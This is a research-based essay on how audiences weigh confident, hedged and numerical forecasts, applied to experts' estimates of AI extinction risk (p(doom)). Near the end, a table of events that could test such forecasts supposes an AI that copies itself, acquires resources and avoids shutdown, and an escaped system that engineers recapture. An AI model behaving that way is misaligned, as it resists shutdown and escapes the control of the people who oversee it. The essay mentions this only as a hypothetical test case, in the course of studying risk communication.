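A speaker with a perfect record on near-certain forecasts loses two points of trust for making the statement about AI, instead of 26. But a speaker with two failures in 20 is trusted less than someone with no record. Only near-certain forecasts can be used this way, since a good record at 60 or 70 per cent is little evidence of what a person means by 99.

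The ratio of three to one is the weakest part of the calculation. It may even have been below one in the Good Judgment Project, where people who made more extreme forecasts were slightly more accurate. But those forecasters expected to be scored. Commentators on AI extinction don't, so they risk less by overclaiming, which probably raises the ratio.

### Do these failure rates apply to AI extinction?

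Tetlock's 15 per cent depends partly on the design of his questions, so it should not be read as the chance that an event an AI expert calls impossible will happen. One of the three outcomes on each question had to occur, which gave an outcome picked at random a one in three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. Outcomes that experts called sure things came true at odds of 73 to 27, higher than the random odds by a factor of about 5.4. For outcomes given "little or no chance", the odds were lower than random by a factor of about 2.8.

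If those factors carried over, a listener who gave AI extinction a 5 per cent chance would go up to 22 per cent after hearing one expert call it certain, and down to 1.8 per cent after hearing one call it impossible. Both changes are substantial, but far smaller than if the listener took the experts at their word. Accepting a forecast of 99.9 per cent would multiply the listener's odds by about 19,000.

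The true factors for AI may be smaller still. According to Moore and colleagues, Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, but by over 20 points for long-term forecasts within their own field and about three points for short-term forecasts outside it. AI researchers who predict extinction are making long-term forecasts in or near their own field.

Expertise can sometimes improve long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Nuclear programmes also leave visible traces for years before a test, and specialists could learn from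 earlier programmes, whereas nobody has observed an AI system more capable than people getting out of control.

Few people are near-certain about AI, and they are not a random sample. Tetlock's experts were anonymous and answered questions he had chosen, whereas commentators on AI choose their own question, and those who feel surest have the most reason to write a book about it. If thousands of researchers each make an honest estimate with some random error, the most extreme estimates will tend to contain the largest errors, and the public is most likely to hear those.

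Journalists then select for confidence again. In the example above, 70 of the 100 commentators are reliable, and seven reliable and nine unreliable ones are near-certain. If a producer invites only those 16, 44 per cent of the guests will be reliable. Viewers who already distrust television pundits for this reason would be counting the same evidence twice if they trusted a guest even less for sounding certain, because the producer chose the guest for that certainty.

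Two defences of hedgehogs apply to AI. The economist John Cochrane argued that they are better at conditional forecasts, which Tetlock's study didn't capture, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about superintelligence is conditional. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock doubt that hedgehogs are better at such forecasts, and add that these are hard to test because the forecaster can always say the conditions weren't quite met. The second defence, which they find more plausible, is that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular successes, though they also raise many false alarms. Whether the successes justify the false alarms is a value judgement. Someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is a thousand times worse than a false alarm should want hedgehogs to keep issuing warnings.

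## How hedged and numerical claims affect trust

A warning helps only if people believe it, and many experts assume that audiences won't believe a speaker who admits doubt. In 2017 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". Psychologists have tested this assumption with hedged claims, which express uncertainty in words, as a range or as a probability. Some hedges reduce trust in the speaker, but others hardly reduce it.

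### Ranges and verbal caveats

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group read only the estimate, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read the estimate with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust across the three topics, on a seven-point scale.

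| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The caveat lowered trust in both the number and the writers, while the range made no statistically significant difference. Over all four experiments, the caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21, while the range lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03. A randomly chosen reader of the plain version would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader of the caveat version about 65 per cent of the time, and more than a randomly chosen reader of the range version about 54 per cent of the time. If hedging had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent.

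Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in the number is reasonable. A reader who learns for the first time that unemployment figures are estimates should rely on them a little less. Loss of trust in the source matters more to a commentator, and giving a range caused almost none.

In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range didn't change how uncertain readers thought the number was. They probably couldn't tell whether 142,000 people was a wide margin. Listeners may find it easier to judge the width of "1 to 20 per cent", since people know that probabilities run from 0 to 100, but the experiment gives no evidence of this.

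Readers also miss some hedges. They thought "an estimated 116,000" was as certain as "116,000". Someone who writes of "an estimated 10 per cent chance" of extinction may believe they have warned readers that the figure is rough, when most readers haven't noticed.

The BBC experiment was the most realistic. On 15 October 2019, the BBC's site randomly showed visitors one of three versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the official rate of 3.9 per cent thought the rate less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. However, the verbal version said only "an estimated 3.9%", so the experiment didn't test the kind of caveat that had lowered trust online. Readers also rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7, and a stranger making claims about AI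 on social media may not be trusted as much to begin with.

All these figures described the past or present, whereas a p(doom) is a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of figure in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In their first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught Covid needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number and didn't affect trust in its source. In the second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range had as little effect on trust in projections of future deaths as on trust in current figures. Caveats without numbers could lower trust in both the figure and the source.

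### Separating the adviser from the advice

A speaker who adds a caveat such as "it could be higher or lower" acknowledges that the estimate may be wrong, but also sounds unsure. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated these two effects in 11 studies with 4,806 people, published in 2018 as *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for being right. For each game they received advice, supposedly from a different person. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from betting markets.

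Gaertig and Simmons varied how confident the adviser sounded and how certain the advice was. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples. An adviser who says "The Chicago Cubs will win this game" sounds confident and gives certain advice. Putting "I am not sure, but I think" in front makes the adviser sound unsure. An adviser who says "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" sounds perfectly confident but gives uncertain advice.

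People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure, but with one exception they didn't rate advice lower for being uncertain. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post, quotes the results for most of the wordings tested.

| Wording | Rating compared with "will win" |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Better |
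| "I am 57% confident that …" | The same |
| "… are more likely to win" | No worse |
| "… will probably win" | Worse |

When people had to choose between two advisers, more than four in five chose the one who gave an approximate chance over the one who gave a flat prediction, whichever came first.

In these results, people rated "there is a 57% chance" above a flat prediction, but "I am 57% confident" only level with it. A paper in the journal *Cognition* reports a similar preference in its title, *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”*. This is awkward for anyone stating a p(doom), which is one person's credence, so the personal wording is the accurate one. Evan Hubinger used it when he wrote "I personally think". A commentator who wants more trust has a reason to say "there is a 10 per cent chance" instead, which makes an opinion sound like a measurement.

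People also preferred higher probabilities, such as 73 or 85 per cent, to ones near 50, according to INSEAD Knowledge. This makes sense for a bet on a baseball game, because a forecast of 50 per cent doesn't help anyone pick a winner, but the same forecast can be very useful when the event is a catastrophe. If listeners have the same preference when they hear about AI risk, they will be less impressed by Paul Christiano's estimate of 50 per cent than by someone else's 85, regardless of which is more accurate.

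Sports fans know that upsets happen, so a prediction stated with certainty may sound foolish to them. But audiences may expect experts to know how many people are unemployed, and so take a caveat about the number as a sign of incompetence. Predictions about human extinction from AI are probably more like sports predictions, since few people think anyone can be sure about them.

Good ratings don't guarantee that people will act on advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested this in 12 further studies with 17,615 people. Participants made a prediction, saw the best guess of an adviser (usually a statistical model) and decided which to use. Some also saw a confidence interval, for example a 75 per cent chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In the sports studies, the interval made people about three percentage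 points more likely to choose the adviser's guess.

In one study, 3,622 people predicted US deaths from Covid and could revise their predictions after seeing a model's figure. The weight they gave the figure was the fraction of the distance they moved towards it, so someone who started at 2, saw 10 and settled on 6 gave it a weight of 0.5. Adding an interval to the figure raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.52.

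These gains are small and, importantly, were not limited to good advice. In one of the baseball studies, researchers gave some participants good advice and others advice with a large random error added. Participants followed the good advice more often, by about eight points, so they could partly tell the difference. But adding an interval made both kinds of advice more persuasive by about the same amount.

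This gives some experimental support to the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people trust a number even when it is a guess. If the baseball result applies to AI, putting a range around a p(doom) will make it slightly more convincing even if the speaker made up both ends.

### Ranges with an open end

Ranges may increase trust only when they include both a best and a worst case. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed a representative sample of 1,174 Americans a scientific prediction of sea level rise. Some saw only the most likely figure, some also saw the worst case, and some saw both the best and the worst case. Adding both cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, but adding only the worst case did not.

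Half of the participants then read one more sentence, which Stanford News (2019) quotes: "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." It wiped out the gain from giving both ends, as Howe recounts in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" gives no upper limit, so it probably wouldn't increase trust the way a closed range can. "1 to 20 per cent" might. But anyone who gives that range for AI extinction should add that a future discovery could make the danger far larger or smaller, which is the same kind of admission as the storm surge sentence. Climate scientists can leave out storm surge and still have a well-founded range for sea level, but a forecaster of AI extinction who leaves out the unknowns hides most of the problem.

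### Three kinds of uncertainty

Howe's two results fit a pattern in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020). The review covers 48 publications, containing 68 experiments on 38,947 people, and sorts them by the kind of uncertainty the message described. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example for AI | Main effects on belief, trust or intentions |
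|---|---|---|
| Technical: a range, probability or margin of error | "The chance is 1 to 20 per cent" | Positive or none |
| Consensus: experts or studies disagree | "Some experts say 99 per cent and others say zero" | Often negative |
| Deficient: an admitted gap in knowledge | "Nobody has studied a system this capable" | Mixed |

They also describe a fourth kind, the general reminder that later research could overturn any finding, but few experiments had tested it.

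Gustafson and Rice state the first two results a little too strongly. They write that technical uncertainty never had a negative effect, but their table lists a 1995 study of chemical hazards in which it raised trust while lowering perceived expertise. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that people trusted numbers slightly less when they were given with ranges. Gustafson and Rice also write that disagreement never had a positive effect, but their table includes a study of electromagnetic fields in which it improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge.

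Seventeen of the publications found that disagreement among scientists had a negative effect, but by the table's coding only about four of them found that it made the message or its source less credible. Many of the others found that readers thought scientists were less certain, which is the correct conclusion to draw on hearing that scientists disagree.

However carefully speakers word their estimates, and whether or not they give a range, anyone who reads Roman Yampolskiy's 99 per cent and Yann LeCun's near-zero in the same article will learn that experts disagree. Agreement among experts wouldn't persuade everyone, though. In one study in the review, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that a certain share of experts, such as 60, 80 or 98 per cent, agreed about an environmental policy. More agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who didn't,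 possibly because they suspected collusion.

*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) found that people trusted and used information less when a label said the evidence was of low or uncertain quality. The IPCC-style grades for AI extinction, "limited evidence, low agreement", combine such a label with a statement that experts disagree. A commentator who publishes those grades should expect readers to trust the estimate somewhat less. That loss of trust is appropriate, because the grades are meant to tell readers how little evidence supports the estimate, but it gives less scrupulous commentators a reason to leave them out.

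### When the facts change

The experiments so far measured trust just after people read a claim. During the pandemic, researchers also measured it after the claim turned out to be wrong. For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective and would significantly drive down infections. The rest read that it was 50 to 70 per cent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" drive infections down. Everyone then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

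The two groups trusted the official equally at first, though Batteux and colleagues had expected the hedged announcement to do worse. After the bad news, trust fell further, by 0.34 standard deviations, among people who had read the confident version, and so did their willingness to get vaccinated. The official who hedged kept more trust even though the true figure was outside the hedged range too. The hedged version included a range, a reason for it and softer promises, so the experiment can't show which of these preserved trust.

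In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new Covid vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), one version of the statement admitted no uncertainty, one admitted it without giving a reason, and the other two attributed it to either the small number of people vaccinated so far or the difficulty of tracking patients. Admitting uncertainty protected the authority against a loss of trust when new evidence contradicted it. In a two-stage experiment on Covid vaccines with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz et al. also found that reporting uncertainty did governments little harm at first, and they recommend reporting it.

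Other pandemic research found a larger loss of trust. Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans and concluded that stressing the uncertainty in projections can erode trust in science in some contexts, and that playing it down could win more support for science-based policies in the short term. Kerr and colleagues cite a similar result, in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. In their own test on projections, they found almost no such loss, but they asked about trust in the people behind a particular figure, not in scientists in general.

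The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Kreps and Kriner also found that reversals could shrink the benefit of playing down uncertainty or even turn it into a loss. They disagree with Batteux's team mainly about whether hedging lowers trust at first.

In Batteux's experiment, the contradiction came a week after the announcement, but nothing is likely to contradict a forecast of AI extinction for years. A commentator who sounds certain about extinction may therefore keep any short-term gain in trust without facing the reversal that would cancel it. Forecasts of AI milestones can fail sooner, so a commentator who is certain about next year's models may have to explain a mistake within months.

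The audience's existing views may also matter. In van der Bles's fourth experiment, on migration to Britain, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figure less, but a hedge affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. More recent work suggests that existing views do change the effect of a hedge. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) started from the hypothesis that a hedge reduces trust more when the evidence supports what people already believe. If this holds for AI, hedged warnings would lose more trust among people who are already worried, and hedged reassurances among people who think the danger is invented. Commentators who mostly address supporters would then lose the most trust by hedging.

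### How officials respond to numbers

Governments have to decide what to do about a risk as well as whose estimates to trust. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who received them in words. These results contradict the old objection that the experiments were testing, that numerical estimates make decision makers overconfident.

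But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Numbers therefore seem to make people more careful when they receive an estimate but less careful when they produce one. A reader who has only the number can't tell whether it came from one of the least accurate estimators.

More caution among officials wouldn't necessarily favour either side of the argument about AI. Allowing a company to release a very capable system is risky if the danger is real, but so is restricting a whole industry if it isn't. An official who read "10 per cent" instead of "a serious possibility" might hesitate over both and ask for more research, which is sensible only if there is time to do it.

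### Misreadings of p(doom)

None of these experiments asked people to judge a speaker who gave a probability of AI extinction. The surveys of graduates and of Nate Soares's audience at Harvard measured people's own estimates, not how they judged a speaker. Applying the research on hedges to p(doom) assumes that people judge claims about extinction much as they judge claims about vaccines, unemployment and baseball, and they may not. The evidence on how people read these figures in practice consists of a handful of cases.

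Shendruk misstates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030". If the risk is exactly 10 per cent over ten years and equal in each year, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 4.4 per cent. A 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 per cent over the decade if that yearly risk continued. Shendruk's article, which argues against taking the figure seriously, therefore more than doubles the risk that Hubinger described.

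Shendruk also lists five well-known p(doom) figures in a table, without giving outcomes or dates. The entry for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is "greater than 0 per cent", while Elon Musk's is 10 to 30 per cent. Altman's figure rules out only a probability of zero, so it is consistent with every other figure in the table, but a reader would naturally take it as the lowest.

When Lina Khan offered 15 per cent as a sign of optimism, Narayanan and Kapoor understood the number but didn't accept that it was low. A range or caveat would not have prevented this disagreement. Fifteen per cent is less than a third of the average estimate among Soares's Harvard audience and about 40 times the median superforecaster's estimate. Khan could have been clearer by saying whose estimates she was comparing hers with.

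Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, how people respond to such statements by showing each person one of four versions of Hubinger's post: without a number, with "more than 10 per cent", with a closed range, or with an admission that nobody knows. In van der Bles's experiments, a verbal caveat lowered trust in the source by about 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 390 people per version, or roughly 1,600 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small between two versions. They could also ask the same people a few days later what risk the post had described and over what period, to find out how often people remember "more than" and "within the next decade".

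## How audiences treat confident speakers

Readers of a post about AI may remember how sure the writer sounded even if they forget the exact figure. When listeners know little else about a speaker, they tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Researchers have tested it with extreme probabilities, statements such as "I'm confident" and an assured manner, and audiences don't respond to all of these in the same way.

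### Two advisers with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. Both advisers picked the right direction for the same 18 stocks. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser was about 15 percentage points more confident each time, such as saying 80 per cent when the moderate one said 65. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the extreme adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In one experiment, the extreme adviser's confidence also led students to think that this adviser had been right more often.

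The students may have judged the advisers by counting who did better on each stock, which can be misleading. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75 per cent for every pick and the extreme adviser says 90. The extreme adviser is closer to the truth on the 18 correct picks and further from it on the six mistakes, and so wins 18 to 6 by that count. But the Brier score penalises those six mistakes so heavily that the extreme adviser's average is worse, at 0.21 compared with 0.19.

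Lower probability estimates seem to make forecasts less credible. Neto (2023) found this effect in samples that included experts and students, and on subjects such as recessions and sales. If it applies to AI, someone who gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance will seem less credible than someone who gives it 90 per cent. The sceptic might avoid this by stating the same forecast as a 99 per cent chance of no catastrophe.

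### When confidence is a good guide

Following the more confident person works well if that person's confidence comes from better evidence and both people want the same result. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pairs of students. In the first experiment, each student had a composite picture of a suspect and the same nine photographs. One student's picture closely resembled one of the photographs, while the other's didn't strongly resemble any. They could talk but couldn't see each other's picture. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose differently.

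The student with the better picture persuaded the other on 61 per cent of trials and was persuaded on 32 per cent. In the second experiment, students judged the sizes of simple shapes, which left them little to discuss except how sure they were. The figures in that experiment were 86 and 8 per cent. A third experiment found almost the same pattern whether students talked face to face or used instant messaging, so people can apparently convey confidence without gestures or tone of voice.

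Some students gave each other probabilities. One asked a partner for a percentage, heard "near 75 to 80", said this was a lot higher than their own, and accepted the partner's choice. The two had the same goal, and comparing percentages let them work out which of them probably knew more, as advocates of stating probabilities hope it will.

Even in these favorable conditions, the heuristic sometimes failed. Students who more often suggested an answer first were more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Among students with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were also more persuasive.

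Pulford and colleagues don't expect the confidence heuristic to work on a used-car dealer's customers, because the dealer may know more about the car but wants to sell it. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2018) make a similar point about politicians, who may sound confident because they want votes. Commentators on AI share their listeners' interest in survival, but many also have a company, a research programme or a book to promote. Their confidence also may not come from better evidence, since near-certain political forecasts have often failed.

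### After a mistake

Confident speakers can lose more credibility than hesitant ones when listeners catch them in an error. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible. The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and others reported this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). They think people were judging calibration, since someone who was sure about one thing and wrong may be wrong about other things they are sure of.

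Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how confidence and accuracy affect an adviser's credibility. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, after receiving advice from someone who had supposedly seen the whole body. The confident adviser was 95 per cent sure on average, and the hesitant one 30 per cent. Each adviser was either right all five times or wrong all five times. In the first study, 184 people saw the correct weight after each guess and later rated their adviser's credibility.

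| Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

In a second study, with 377 people, one group learned for free how accurate the adviser was, one never learned it, and one could buy the information. The table shows how far people moved from their own guess towards the adviser's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

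| Information about accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (not a statistically significant difference) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When people couldn't check the advice, an adviser who was always wrong persuaded them as much as one who was always right. They rated a confident, accurate adviser lower when they couldn't check the advice (3.54) than when they could see that it was right (4.41), but they followed the advice about equally in both cases.

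When people could buy information to check their adviser, they did so only 22 per cent of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35 per cent bought any, compared with 53 per cent of those with a hesitant one, even though a confident adviser's mistakes would have mattered more.

Some of the trust people place in confident speakers is reasonable. If one adviser claims to be 95 per cent sure and another only 30 per cent, the second is telling people not to rely too heavily on the advice, and anyone who believes both will follow the first more closely. But an adviser who says "95 per cent" without good grounds gets the same trust until someone checks.

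### Confidence in words and in manner

The penalty for a mistake that comes to light depends on how the speaker expressed confidence. In Tenney, Meikle and colleagues' *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), participants chose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs, with a cash prize at stake. Some read two candidates' statements about how they had done in a practice round. The confident candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious one expected to be below average. Other participants watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident one stretched his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. All participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

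A later experiment used silent signs of confidence, such as candidates nodding and moving quickly while they used a tablet. The researchers told some participants that the candidates were doing the practice round, and told others that the candidates were rating products online.

| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate at first | Chose him after learning the scores |
|---|---|---|
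| In words, about the practice round | 68% | 40% |
| In manner, while talking about himself | 69% | 67% |
| In manner, while doing the practice round | 83% | 47% |
| In manner, while rating products | 77% | 63% |

People mostly overlooked misplaced confidence in someone's manner unless they could connect it to the task he had done badly on. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, because someone who sits confidently hasn't claimed anything that a test score could disprove. The comparison of verbal confidence was slightly unfair to the confident candidate, since his rival had correctly predicted a poor score and may have earned credit for that.

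Predictions can also leave room for denial. In Medical Xpress (2018), Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, discusses Ken Adelman's prediction that war in Iraq would be a "cakewalk". He thinks Adelman gained some deniability by talking about the future but lost it by choosing that word, since a single death is enough to dispute it.

A commentator who talks about AI extinction with calm authority but gives no probability or date may keep listeners' trust whatever happens, because listeners have no specific claim against which to judge the speaker's confidence.

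### Exact figures as a sign of competence

Exact numbers can also make a speaker seem confident. In a study by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer, participants saw price suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from audience members and chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who gave more exact figures, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans may use false precision to seem like experts.

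The effect has limits. The psychologists Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz found that people expect an estimate in days to be more exact than the same estimate in years, but not when they doubt that the speaker is being cooperative. *Context, precision, and social perception* found that how people judge a speaker who says "forty-nine minutes" or "around fifty" also depends on the setting. Collins and Mandel (2019) note in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that precision may not impress people who think it is unwarranted.

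Readers of a p(doom) can't always tell whether its precision is warranted. Someone who saw only the 17.42 per cent in the Effective Altruism Forum essay, and not the guesses behind it, could easily mistake it for a measurement. Nobody will ever discover that the figure should have been 12 per cent, whereas someone who guesses that something costs $63 risks being visibly wrong when the price appears.

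### When the unlikely happens

An event with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five, but people may still think the forecaster was wrong when it does. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters who had said "20%" or "10%–30%" kept more credibility after such an event than those who had said "unlikely". In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, the same team found that the wording made no difference to their credibility before people knew the outcome.

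Collins and Mandel suspected that this wasn't a general preference for numbers. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser, who said that a company's stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, and then deciding not to buy it. People found the adviser more credible for having given the number if the stock then rose, but for having said "unlikely" if it fell. Both effects were large. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had received the favoured wording would rate the adviser higher about three times in four when the stock rose, and slightly less often when it fell. When the adviser instead said "likely" or "about a 70% chance", people found the two wordings equally credible whether the stock rose or fell.

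Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening and sounds like advice against buying, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will happen. Giving a number therefore protects forecasters when the event happens but gets them less credit when it doesn't, which at 20% is four times out of five.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

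Researchers haven't tested these effects on forecasts of AI catastrophe, so applying them there is an inference. The closest match is probably the group in Sah's second study that received no feedback. Sah and colleagues say that predictions by politicians and consultants are often hard to assess because they are vague, have too many conditions or take too long to come true. Most p(doom) estimates have at least one of these problems. If audiences behave as that group did, commentators who are certain of doom or certain of safety keep an unearned advantage over someone who says "perhaps 10 per cent, but I don't know".

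Each participant in the experiment had only one adviser, whereas people following a public debate can hear confident speakers on both sides. They may become more careful about confidence in general, but that doesn't help them decide which side to doubt.

What little feedback audiences get favours optimists. People can see in 2031 that a confident prediction of extinction by 2030 was wrong, but nobody would be alive to see a confident prediction of survival fail. Audiences may also give optimists too much credit for each uneventful year, which is very weak evidence on its own. Wording could also affect how forecasters are judged. Suppose two people both believe the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and one calls extinction "unlikely" while the other says "a 10 per cent chance". If Collins and Mandel's result carries over, the first will look better after every year in which everyone survives.

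Missing feedback affects speakers as well as listeners. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback. It also reports that some experience makes people more confident without making them more accurate. As police officers gain experience, for example, they become more confident that they can spot lies. Someone who has argued about AI extinction for twenty years may have become more confident in the same way.

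Intermediate events could supply some of the missing feedback, provided that commentators say beforehand what they expect.

| Event | Confident claim that it would test |
|---|---|
| AI reaches, or misses, a particular milestone by a stated date | AI will improve very quickly, or hardly at all |
| Independent testers find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly |
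| Engineers regain control of such a system and fix the cause | People will get only one attempt at controlling advanced AI |
| An AI accident kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | The danger is only hype |

Milestones are the most useful of these for now because they come often. The others may not happen for years, and people can dispute what they mean. For instance, if engineers recaptured an escaped system, someone certain of doom could say it was never the dangerous kind.

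Audiences could also read too much into such feedback. The confident witness lost credibility about the accident because of a mistake about something else that day. A commentator who is wrong about next year's models may likewise lose credibility on extinction, even though skill at predicting milestones may not carry over to predicting extinction. Audiences could also read too much into successes, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's winning bet with Paul Christiano, which was about the pace of AI progress and not whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

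Most listeners won't look up a commentator's past forecasts, which are scattered across posts and interviews. Sah's participants seldom gave up even one lottery ticket to see an adviser's record, and they checked confident advisers least. An interviewer could spare listeners the search by reading out a guest's earlier predictions about AI, and how they turned out, before asking for a p(doom).
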